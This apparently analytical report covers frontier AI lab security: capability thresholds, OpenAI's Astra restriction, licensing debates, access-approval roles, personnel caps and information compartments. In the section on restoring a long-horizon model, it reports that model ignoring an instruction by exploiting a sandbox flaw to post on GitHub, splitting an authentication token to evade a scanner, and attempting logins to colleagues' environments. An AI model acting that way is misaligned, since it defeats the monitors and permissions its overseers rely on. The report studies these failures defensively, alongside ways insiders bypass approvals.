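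The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the framework's clearer structure but criticises it for giving no level of assurance for safeguards, so that it "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism seems right, because "sufficiently minimise" can mean almost anything without a number or a test. OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

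### Other companies' thresholds

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, lists conditions for halting development as one of those elements. Companies can withdraw such promises. For example, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards.

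Anthropic's policy has tied security standards to what its models can do. The company first applied its ASL-3 standard (the third of its AI Safety Levels) in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The standard aims to stop most attackers who lack a state's resources, and the accompanying measures included egress limits and two-party authorisation for access to weights. A revision of the policy that month excluded sophisticated insiders, the employees whose access matters most, from the standard's scope, so the standard is better evidence of protection against outsiders than against staff.

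Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly equal to SL2 for models that reach its first biological or cyber threshold, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, so a laboratory could meet the recommendation for a model that helps novices make biological weapons without planning for a malicious employee. The framework leaves the details of personnel access to the underlying security standard.

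### The EU code and the California law

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for developers to show they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders and non-state attackers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act is binding and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

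Developers can easily predict the amount of computation before a run, but not a model's score on a biology test. The harm threshold is also far lower than in the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

To meet the two regimes, OpenAI says it protects unreleased weights with encryption, logging and multi-party approval. It limits interface access to authorised staff and reviews those permissions regularly. It screens employees and contractors, and by default restricts what model-run code can send out of its sandbox. These commitments are more specific about people than the *Preparedness Framework*, but they omit how many people may hold access, how many must approve it and how quickly it expires. The California law likewise leaves the choice of access controls to the developer.

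OpenAI applies its full risk process to models it has deployed externally and to only some internal deployments, where a model might circumvent oversight. A model halfway through training therefore has the protection for unreleased weights but may not yet have had a full risk assessment.

### The Astra decision of 7 August 2026

OpenAI first had to apply its Critical threshold in the summer of 2026, to the then-unreleased model Astra. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached High for cyber abilities.

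OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations over a few days showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company combined these results with expert assessments and concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day without publishing scores. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

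OpenAI paused only the internal activities on the model that fell short of its new security requirements. On 18 August, it said that some Astra training and evaluations met the requirements but that a significant number of workloads were still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to the secured environments first, which was sensible because the company needed that work to find out how dangerous the model was.

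The controls that OpenAI tightened on 7 August were mostly technical. The company isolated testing environments, restricted networks and tools, strengthened the protection and encryption of weights, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also promised to recommend security controls to outside testers. Later that month, OpenAI reported that it had reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force until someone removes them. OpenAI said little else about which employees could use Astra. Its response reflects the breach of Hugging Face in July, which had made the model itself the most obvious threat.

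OpenAI later published better evidence. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reported that Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws previously unknown to the software's maintainers. In expert-led sessions, it also built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's permissions into full control. OpenAI then designated Astra as Critical.

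OpenAI restricted the model 25 days before it was confident that the restrictions were necessary. The strongest point in favour of this decision is that if OpenAI had waited for the browser attack, staff and automated systems would have kept using a Critical model under weaker controls for most of August.

It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. But the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and no such standard was public on 7 August. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company may have specified adequate controls internally before it let any Astra work continue, but outsiders can't check, because it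 decided what Critical security meant after it had a model that needed it. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement.

### Restricting a run before anyone can test the model

Astra also shows a problem that better-written thresholds would not solve. Developers can't evaluate a model until it exists, and by then the run has saved checkpoints and engineers have had access to them. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability in week ten and restricts access, it still can't take back a checkpoint that someone copied in week nine.

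OpenAI relies partly on forecasts. Its rules for Critical models also cover models it forecasts will reach Critical, and it starts work on safeguards when a system appears likely to cross a threshold. If a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company chooses a checkpoint to assess during development. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

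The framework is less strict about derivative models. A model that OpenAI fine-tunes from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have increased significantly. This avoids needless testing of minor variants. But the framework also says that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training than before, so a small run on an existing model may produce unexpected abilities. A safer default would give each run at least the restriction level of its starting model, and a higher one if it uses large-scale reinforcement learning.

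Regular tests during a run can catch forecasts that were too low, provided that restrictions start at a score far enough below the danger threshold. To set that score, the developer should subtract two amounts from the threshold: the most the model could gain before the next results arrive, and the amount by which the test may understate its abilities. Suppose the threshold is 60, the model can gain up to 3 points a week, tests take place every two weeks and grading takes a week. The model could gain 9 points between one test and the results of the next. If the test may also understate its abilities by 5 points, restrictions should start at 46.

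Such margins produce false alarms, which delay work. Engineers who regularly lose access for no visible reason will also find ways around the rules. The main argument for accepting some false alarms is that a developer can loosen a restriction in an afternoon but may never be able to undo a theft.

Since the summer, OpenAI has moved towards triggers that don't depend on a score. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, the company argued that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. It would like this documentation to become a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it calls that goal aspirational. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed one safety review before moving from research to internal use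 and another before release. The company also said that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

This is probably the better design, because a developer always knows whether it is about to start a large reinforcement learning run but often doesn't know whether the result will be Critical. Capability thresholds are still useful for deciding when to add restrictions beyond that baseline.

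### Should governments approve runs in advance?

In all these arrangements, the developer judges its own model. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran the tests, chose the controls and decided they were good enough. It said it would work with government agencies to test Astra, but it did not need anyone's permission to continue training.

Some governments have required developers to report large training runs. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria for systemic risk. The developer can learn this before the run begins. The law presumes that a model meets the criteria if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

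Others have proposed requiring permission. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain level of capability. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system later that year. The select-agent rules are a precedent, since a laboratory needs a certificate before it obtains a listed pathogen. Supporters can also argue that developers have incentives to put growth ahead of safety, and that a licence applies before any damage is done, while a lawsuit comes afterwards. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as alleging a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The allegation is untested.

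The most serious objection is that an agency would have little to examine. Before a run, it could see the amount of computation, the security plan and the developer's forecast. Computation is a poor guide to danger because methods improve. At the eight-month halving rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, producing an equally capable model takes only an eighth as much computation after two years, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would miss a run that needed only 1.25 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold every year would help but would bring in many more companies, most of them doing harmless work.

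Licensing might also entrench the largest developers, which can most easily pay for lawyers and withstand delays, and it would not bind developers in other countries. Applications would create a new security problem, because a detailed description of a planned run contains algorithmic insights. An agency holding such descriptions from every leading company would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service. Officials could avoid much of this risk by reading the plans on the developer's premises, although they would still remember what they read.

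These objections are much weaker against notification. A short notice that states the size of the run, the restriction level and the person responsible reveals little of technical value, and it lets a government ask questions before the first checkpoint exists. Mandatory approval is easier to defend for runs that start from a model its developer has already designated as Critical. The agency could then examine test results as well as a forecast, and very few companies would need to apply.

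## Assigning roles and approving access

A developer has to approve a restricted run and, separately, each person's access to it. Approving the run means agreeing that staff may train, test or use a model in a particular setting. Approving access means agreeing that a named engineer may do a stated task. Approval of a run shouldn't entitle everyone on the team to copy its checkpoints, and an engineer with valid access to a cluster shouldn't be able to start an unapproved run.

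### Six roles

A restricted run needs at least six roles. One person can hold more than one of them, but some combinations remove the protection.

| Role | Job | Who should not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Answers for the run, states its purpose and asks for approval | Anyone who approves the run |
| Operator | Starts, changes and repairs the run | Anyone who approves operators' access or reviews their logs |
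| Security approver | Grants or refuses access | Anyone on the run's team or managed by its owner |
| Evaluation lead | Plans the dangerous-capability tests and reports the results | The owner |
| Stopper | Can halt the run at any hour without asking | Nobody, but at least one stopper should work outside the team |
| Log reviewer | Compares what people did with what they had permission to do | Operators, approvers, the evaluation lead and anyone who can edit the logs |

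An owner whose run is behind schedule has a reason to approve a hurried request, so the security approver should work outside the owner's team and report to a different manager. The evaluation lead needs similar independence, because a high score on a dangerous-capability test could delay the owner's release. Operators shouldn't review the logs, because an operator who did could copy a checkpoint and mark the copy as routine maintenance. Approvers shouldn't review them either, because the review should also catch approvers' mistakes.

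One person should be able to stop a run, but restarting it should require two. Suppose a cluster costs $50,000 an hour, the software saves a checkpoint every hour, and staff need three hours to establish that an alarm was false. The false alarm would cost at most $200,000, for three idle hours and up to an hour of lost training. Letting a real theft continue while someone looks for a second signature would probably be much worse. A disgruntled engineer could still abuse the power to stop runs, much as Terry Childs abused his administrative access in San Francisco, so that power shouldn't include deleting checkpoints or locking out colleagues.

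A small developer can manage with four people if the owner also operates the run and the security approver is also the stopper. Anthropic claimed in 2023 that even new laboratories without the resources of a large enterprise could implement two-party control. This is plausible for the software, but finding an approver with no stake in the run is harder at a company of 15 people who all own shares whose value depends on the next model.

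### One request from start to finish

Suppose an engineer on the evaluation team wants to ask a reduced-refusal model biology questions. In the design Anthropic recommended, nobody has persistent access to the critical systems, so the engineer has to ask a coworker for time-limited access and give a business justification. This kind of permission, which covers a stated task and expires automatically, is called just-in-time access.

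The justification should be specific enough for someone to check afterwards. "Model testing" could cover almost anything. If the engineer instead writes "Run the 300 virology questions on the 12 June checkpoint by Friday", the log reviewer can see whether they sent 4,000 questions or used a different checkpoint.

The engineer then needs the narrowest permission that will do the job, which here means being able to send questions to one model through the test script, without access to the storage that holds its weights. Finding the right permission can be tedious, and people in a hurry tend to ask for a broad one they know will work. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes an internal service called AccessManager that is designed to fix this. A user searches for a resource, and an OpenAI model (GPT-4 at the time) suggests specific roles that would give access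 to it. People still check the suggestion, because the model may propose the wrong role.

AccessManager sends the request to the approvers designated by the resource's policy. Access to storage that contains model weights requires multi-party approval, while less sensitive resources can have a lighter rule. Applying the lighter rule to the engineer in this example would be a mistake, even though the engineer won't access the weights, because a reduced-refusal model's answers alone can be dangerous.

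"Multi-party approval" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's two-party control counts the requester as one of the two people, so a corrupt requester needs only one corrupt approver, whereas a rule that requires two approvers besides the requester would take two. OpenAI doesn't specify in its post which kind of rule it means. A developer that adopts such a rule should write down how many people must agree and whether the requester is one of them.

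The engineer's permission ends on Friday evening. In AccessManager, permission for sensitive resources lapses unless someone renews it. Suppose the engineer needs access for two four-hour sessions a month, or 8 of about 720 hours. If access is limited to those sessions, a thief who steals the engineer's login at a random moment has about a 1% chance of being able to use the model immediately, compared with 100% under standing access. But the thief can wait for the next session, and expiry doesn't protect answers the engineer has already saved elsewhere.

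The request record should include the stated purpose, the exact permission, the approver's name, the start and end times, and a link to the logs of what the engineer did. The developer should also keep records of refused and withdrawn requests, because a requester may keep resubmitting a request until they find a more lenient approver.

An operator should be able to take emergency access alone when a request can't wait for an approver, such as when a storage fault threatens a run at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The system should alert the security approver immediately and end the access after an hour or two. On the next working day, the log reviewer should examine every command the operator ran. Emergency access should not allow anyone to export weights, which a repair will rarely require. OpenAI says that exceptions are sometimes vital to its research and need "appropriate compensating controls",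 meaning other protections that make up for the missing one.

### Ways around the approver

An approval system protects only the resources placed behind it. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* relays a November 2026 Reuters report in which five people familiar with the matter described internal warnings about security at OpenAI. They said the company kept much of its code in one shared repository, where staff could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that its most sensitive projects were in separate systems with restricted access, and that the repository contained neither the model weights nor all the critical information.

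The sources are anonymous, and OpenAI's reply may well be accurate. But both accounts are compatible with AccessManager working as OpenAI described it. Employees don't request access to material that is already open to them, so the approval records would show no problem.

People can also act through software that has more access than they do. The program that runs a training job can read the weights, so an engineer who can change the program without review can make it copy the weights. OpenAI therefore requires multi-party approval to merge code into the branch it uses to deploy its research infrastructure. It also restricts who can create or trigger the automated processes that build and test that code. The sources in Mediafax's article say that researchers often changed some internal testing tools without a rigorous security check of each change. If so, those tools were less protected than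 the infrastructure they ran on.

The list of approvers needs protection as well. An administrator who can edit it without anyone else's approval can add a friend, have the friend approve a request, and then restore the old list. Changing the list should therefore require at least as many approvals as granting the most sensitive permission it controls.

### Who chooses the approver

Suppose a company has 20 people who can approve access to checkpoints, and each has a 0.1% chance of being willing to help a colleague steal a checkpoint. If the requester can choose the approver, the theft needs only one willing person among the 20, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.999^20, or about 2%. If the system assigns an approver at random, the probability falls to 0.1%. Random assignment makes the requester about 20 times less likely to succeed, and it needs no additional staff.

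The 2% figure assumes that the requester can safely find the willing colleague. But each person the requester approaches may report the conversation, and a requester who asks only three people has about a 0.3% chance of finding a willing one. On the other hand, colleagues who are friends may already know who would help. The 0.1% figure is invented, and nobody has good data on how often approvers collude.

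Carelessness is probably more common than collusion. Suppose 5 of the 20 approvers never read what they approve. A requester who can choose an approver will go to one of them, without having to bribe or persuade anyone. Random assignment reduces the chance of getting a careless approver to 25%. With two randomly assigned approvers, the chance that both are careless is 5/20 × 4/19, or about 5%. The second approver helps this much only if neither can see the other's decision before making their own. Otherwise, a conscientious approver may assume that a colleague has already checked the details.

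The system should also keep the same approver when a requester withdraws a request and resubmits it, and show that approver the earlier versions. Otherwise, a requester with a friend among the 20 approvers could keep resubmitting until the system picks the friend. If it picks at random each time, each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching the friend, and the chance of reaching them within 14 attempts is just over 50%.

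A randomly assigned approver from another part of the company may not understand whether the task needs the access. For the most sensitive permissions, a developer could require one approver who knows the project and can judge whether the request makes technical sense, and another whom the system picks at random from the security staff. The requester would then need the second person's approval even if the first is a close friend.

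### Bad approvals in the records

An approval rule can remain in the written policy for years after people stop following it. Log reviewers can look for traces of three common failures.

Approvers who handle too many requests stop reading them. If a request takes three minutes to read properly, an approver who receives 60 in a day needs three hours. If the log shows all 60 approved within 20 minutes, the approver almost certainly didn't read them. Justifications copied from one request to the next are another sign. A refusal rate of zero is weaker evidence, since staff may be discussing doubtful requests informally and never submitting them. Telling approvers to be more careful is unlikely to work for long. It is better to grant low-risk permissions automatically, so that the approver sees only the requests that deserve attention, perhaps ten a day.

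Shared accounts break the link between an action and a person. If a team shares an administrator login, one engineer can submit a request from a personal account and approve it from the shared one, and the record will show two parties. Possible signs of sharing include activity around the clock and logins from two distant cities within an hour. Software accounts need the same scrutiny, because several engineers may be able to direct the same software. The developer should give each program its own account and record who started each job.

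Exceptions become permanent when people keep renewing them. A seven-day permission that someone has renewed 25 times has lasted half a year, although every entry looks temporary. The reviewer should therefore add up how long each person has held a permission without a break. Emergency access can also become permanent. If the same operator uses it every weekend, the most likely explanation is that the company needs a weekend approver, but until it appoints one, the operator effectively has standing access.

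The reviewer can also check who approves whose requests. If requests are assigned randomly among 20 approvers, each should handle about 5% of any one person's requests over time. If one colleague has handled 40% of a person's last 50 requests, that is very unlikely to be chance.

### Approving the run itself

The published rules on individual access are more concrete than those on who may approve a run. The most detailed public description relevant to run approval is OpenAI's November 2026 account of its two safety reviews, one before internal deployment and one before release.

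日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that once OpenAI deploys a model internally, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. Before allowing this, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and whether monitors can reliably detect bad behaviour. Some tests replay records of staff using Codex, the company's coding assistant. This review therefore partly decides what the model may access, and that access is far broader than most employees request.

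The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, advises on such decisions. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* records that the group dates from the framework's first version, in December 2023. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group's recommendations range from approving deployment to requesting more tests or stronger protections. The company's leadership can accept or reject them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

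In the November account, OpenAI says that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the group, which leaves open whether a model can advance without the group's review. The group does have the final say on whether to disclose an incident when staff disagree, according to 日本時事新聞.

In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, advised OpenAI to stop letting its leaders override the group. The advice has merit because an executive who wants to release a model this quarter has the same conflict of interest as an owner who approves access to their own run, with much more money at stake. OpenAI's leaders could answer that they are accountable for the company and should make its largest decisions. The group's members are also OpenAI leaders, so giving them the final say wouldn't make the decision independent.

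A narrower rule would address most of the institute's concern. Leaders could be stricter than the group recommends, but they would need the board committee's agreement before being more lenient. This would keep executives in charge of ordinary decisions and involve the board only when the company's safety advisers had objected.

The committee may not currently have enough power for this. HTML.it's *OpenAI lancerà nuovo comitato di sicurezza “indipendente”* reported in 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, can delay a model's launch until the company addresses safety concerns. The article questioned the committee's independence, since all its members also sat on OpenAI's board. Delaying a launch also comes too late to address some of the most serious risks. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in, for example, was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A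 committee with authority over dangerous models should also be able to stop their training and internal use.

### Connecting the approval to the job

Approval has little effect if engineers can start the job without it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research jobs in which models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Approving each workload is more work than approving a model once, but a single approval would be too coarse because the same model can be much more dangerous with internet access than without it.

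OpenAI has since built this kind of approval into its software. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research workload in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case, the structured argument about risk that OpenAI wants for frontier training. When a researcher starts a job, the code gets a unique ID from a central service called Control Room. The job sends this ID with each request for model output, and the system that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job is still authorised. If Control Room is unavailable, the job gets no output.

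This is much better than a signed document in a folder, because the job should fail if an engineer skips the approval. But a valid ID doesn't prove that the job matches its safety case. A researcher might link a new experiment to last month's case because the two experiments look similar, or change the tools available to the model after getting approval. Someone outside the research team should compare a sample of jobs with their safety cases. A material change to the tools, the data or the size of a run should require a new approval.

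The approval should include the conditions under which it ends. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk of a model covered by its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. Approvers could keep the same kind of record for a training run. For example, an approver who accepts a run because its cluster has no internet connection could write that the approval ends if anyone adds one.

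### Restoring access to a long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case in which the company withdrew a model from internal use and later restored it. The model, which is unreleased, can work on a problem by itself for very long periods. OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to it and monitored their use.

The model did things that tests before deployment had not revealed. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, a scanner detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password, and blocked the model. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled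 it while the program was running, so that the scanner would not find it.

The second case shows a weakness of approving one action at a time. Each step may look acceptable even when the whole sequence would not. People can exploit this too, for example by getting permission to read a checkpoint on Monday and to send files to an outside partner on Wednesday. An approver who sees only Wednesday's request has no reason to refuse it, so the request form should also show the permissions the person or model already has.

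OpenAI paused internal access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions better over long tasks and built a monitor that examines the model's work on a task as a whole. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

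Pausing first and restoring limited access later was the right order, but the evidence for the restoration is fairly thin. OpenAI didn't publish how many situations it replayed or how many bad actions the monitor missed. It acknowledged that a replay doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour, so a good result could partly be luck. In one of the low-severity misses, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing environments, with no good reason to do so. A security team would probably have questioned an employee who did the same.

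The post also does not identify who approved the model's renewed access or what standard it had to meet first. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may resume the work after judging the alarm false. This is convenient, but it leaves the decision to the person waiting for the result. Users could reasonably dismiss alarms about minor matters, but an alarm about an attempt to leave the sandbox should go to someone outside the project.

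Since restoring access, OpenAI has continued to adjust the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Some adjustment is sensible, because users who face constant false alarms will learn to dismiss them all. But each adjustment changes the safeguards that justified restoring access, and a series of small ones could leave a much weaker monitor that nobody would have approved in one step. Any change that makes the monitor less sensitive should therefore require approval from whoever approved the restoration, after they have seen the results of rerunning the replay tests with the new settings.

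## Limiting how many people know what

An approver who judges each request on its merits can still let in too many people, because the fortieth engineer who asks to read a checkpoint may have as good a reason as the first. A personnel cap, a fixed limit on how many people may hold a given kind of access at once, forces someone to consider the total. The other main tool is the compartment, a separately controlled body of information with its own list of authorised people. Compartments reduce what each authorised person can learn.

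### Setting a cap

It is better for a developer to base access limits on the work that needs doing than on the number of people who have access today, because freezing the current number would preserve every unnecessary permission already granted. For example, to cap the number of people who can read stored checkpoints during a training run, a developer would list the tasks that require this permission, how many people must do each task at once, and how many it needs after allowing for nights, holidays and illness.

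| Task | People needed at once | People needed with cover |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the checkpoint storage at any hour | 1 | 5 |
| Move a checkpoint to the evaluation cluster, under a two-person rule | 2 | 3 |
| Debug training code that loads the weights | 2 | 3 |
| Investigate a suspected theft | 1 | 2 |

Repairs need five people because a week has 168 hours, and an engineer who works 40 hours a week and is absent 15% of the time covers only 34 of them. The last column adds up to 13, but the cap is 10 because the repair engineer on duty and one of the debuggers can move a checkpoint together, so that task needs nobody extra. The investigators must be separate people, since they may have to investigate the engineers.

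If 60 people have the permission now, 50 of them should lose it. Many of those 50 probably need something narrower, such as a graph of the run's progress or permission to send the model questions.

The count has to include everyone who could read a checkpoint, just as the select-agent rules count everyone who could open the freezer. That includes administrators who can grant themselves permission, even if they never do, and everyone who can get just-in-time access. If 200 engineers can each get an hour's access on request, any of them could steal the checkpoint, although perhaps only two are logged in at any moment. A developer can usefully cap both the number of people who can get access and the number logged in at once.

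Staff should know the cap on each access list and how many names are currently on it, so that they can ask why a list capped at 10 has 14. Fewer people should see the names themselves, since a foreign intelligence service could use them to decide whom to recruit.

Once the list is full, someone must leave before anyone else can join. This gives a team that wants to add a specialist a reason to remove a colleague who has changed projects. Teams may also hoard places, so a place should lapse if nobody has used it for, say, 60 days. Applied strictly, the limit would prevent people who are leaving from training their replacements, but the developer can reserve one extra place for handovers, set an end date each time, and include that place in the published cap.

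A cap can also be too low. If only one person can repair the storage, the company depends on that person's health and goodwill, and colleagues may start borrowing their login.

People removed from an access list for information still remember what they read, so the developer should also count everyone who has ever been on the list. Rotating staff increases this count. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include mandatory holidays and rotation of duties in the benchmark for their fourth insight security level (ISL4), because irregularities may surface when the regular operator is away. But every stand-in also learns some of what the operator knows. Rotation is therefore better suited to jobs like managing storage, where an operator could tamper with a lot but would learn little worth memorising, than to research on a secret method.

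Published frameworks offer little help in deciding how many people to authorise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and RAND's benchmarks for insight security set no cap, although RAND's benchmarks do include authorisation lists. Omitting a cap is defensible, because 10 people could be more than one run needs and too few for another. But without a cap, a developer can truthfully claim to restrict access to "authorised staff" when it has authorised nearly everyone.

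### What a shorter list is worth

Suppose each person who knows a secret independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 63% for 1,000 people, 4.9% for 50, and 1% for 10. A developer should therefore expect a leak in most years if 1,000 of its staff know the secret, even though each of them is very unlikely to leak it.

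The 0.1% is invented, and the assumption of independence is doubtful because colleagues share many of the causes of leaks. A round of layoffs or a rival's hiring campaign can raise everyone's risk at once. Suppose each person's chance of leaking is 0.05% in nine years out of ten and 0.55% in the tenth. The average is still 0.1%, and the average yearly chance of a leak among 50 people falls only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.6%, but in the bad year it is 24%. A company that plans layoffs should therefore review its access lists before announcing the layoffs.

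Attackers who learn that only ten people know a method can concentrate on those ten. If the extra attention raises each person's chance of leaking to 1%, the chance of at least one leak becomes 9.6%. This is far lower than 63%, but about twice the figure for 50 people who attract no special attention.

Some people pose more risk than others, which the formula doesn't account for. Executives and senior researchers travel, speak at conferences and get offers from rivals, and they are often the hardest people to exclude. Cutting a list from 50 to 10 may remove little of the risk if they are the 10 who remain.

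The risk of a leak also grows with time and turnover. If the same 50 people stay on the list, the chance of a leak over five years is 22%. If ten people leave and are replaced each year, and those who leave remain as likely to leak as before, the chance is about 30%.

The expected number of people who leak a secret is the number who know it multiplied by their average chance of leaking it, whether or not the leaks have common causes. If that chance is 0.1% a year, the expected number is one person a year when 1,000 people know the secret and one a century when ten do.

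### Quotas in US special access programmes

The US Department of Defense (DoD) runs special access programmes, which protect some classified information with stricter rules than its classification alone would require. Its instruction on managing these programmes limits access to the minimum number of people necessary to carry out the programme (DoD, 2013). Each person must have a valid need-to-know, hold the necessary clearance, meet the approved personnel requirements and be able to make a clear and material contribution. The last condition would exclude a researcher who would find a training method only interesting or slightly useful.

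DoD's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) separates the people who recommend access from those who grant it. A programme security manager reviews each nomination and makes a recommendation. Another official, the access approval authority, then decides after consulting people such as the nominee's supervisor and the security officer. These officials receive yearly training on their authority and its limits. DoD also keeps a central database of personnel across all its special access programmes. An AI developer that keeps a separate spreadsheet for each project may not notice when one engineer has access to many projects.

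The manual also covers the management of billets, a military term for posts that one person fills. If access belongs to the billet, the number of billets limits how many people can have access, and a newcomer has to wait for a vacancy or a new billet. To justify a new billet, a manager has to identify work that nobody who already has access can do. This requirement is useful because most access requests are for competent and trustworthy people, so an approver who considers only suitability will keep approving them.

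An AI developer can copy the billets more easily than it can copy the government's means of investigating people and punishing leaks. Limiting access to the minimum number of people needed also doesn't guarantee a short list, since building an aircraft may take several thousand people and a frontier training run may take hundreds. Special access programmes therefore divide information into compartments and sub-compartments, so that most of those people don't learn everything.

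### Compartments from ISL2 to ISL5

RAND's insight security levels make compartments progressively stricter. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary company whose training team has developed a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed to train a model. Dr Chen, a researcher on the data team, has to decide which data to collect next, so she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

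In a company without controls, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. At ISL1 the company has encryption, logging and secure logins. But every employee who can log in can still read the recipe, so an attacker needs only one employee's account to read it too.

Compartments start at ISL2 as an informal need-to-know practice. Dr Chen can't open the training team's files, so her manager asks the team's leader, who sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. The benchmark for this level includes lists of who may see which body of research, but much depends on the leader's judgement, and a busy leader might forward the recipe instead. Even so, ISL2 needs few resources, and an attacker who takes over Dr Chen's account gets only her own team's work and whatever others have sent her.

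At ISL3 the company documents its compartments and gives each one a codeword that reveals nothing about its contents. In the example, the recipe belongs to ALPINE and the data team's work to SUMMIT. A bland name avoids some of the attention hazard that Bostrom described, since a folder called "virus uplift" would attract people looking for dangerous material. Employees sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, and software enforces the access lists. The owner of ALPINE has to authorise Dr Chen's request, and someone cleared for ALPINE writes a summary that omits the techniques. The company also logs the transfer, so the security team can spot an employee who asks for material from one compartment after another, even if each request looks harmless.

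ISL4 adds two-person access and cryptographic separation. Two people authorised for ALPINE must approve the request. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker with full control of every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Dr Chen's copy of the summary carries a unique fingerprint. The operating system marks any document she derives from it and blocks the document's export without a logged exemption. If her copy appears at a competitor, the company can trace it to her, but this doesn't work if she describes the summary to a friend in her own words.

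At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments at once, and people who move between them may have to wait out a cooling-off period. The two teams work in separate, shielded buildings and don't share a network. Dr Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE, so her request goes through administrators who can see that it exists but aren't cleared for its technical content. Two ALPINE researchers prepare the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on removable media at a designated place.

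Simple arithmetic supports the rule against belonging to two compartments. Suppose a method has five parts, and a different group of ten people knows each part. If the chance of a leak through each person is 0.1% a year and leaks are independent, there is a 4.9% chance that at least one part leaks in a year, but only about a one in ten billion chance that all five do. The second figure is unrealistic because one successful hacking campaign could reach all five groups, but it does show how much protection the split can offer. If one manager knows all five parts, the chance that the whole method leaks is at least that manager's own 0.1%, which is about ten million times higher.

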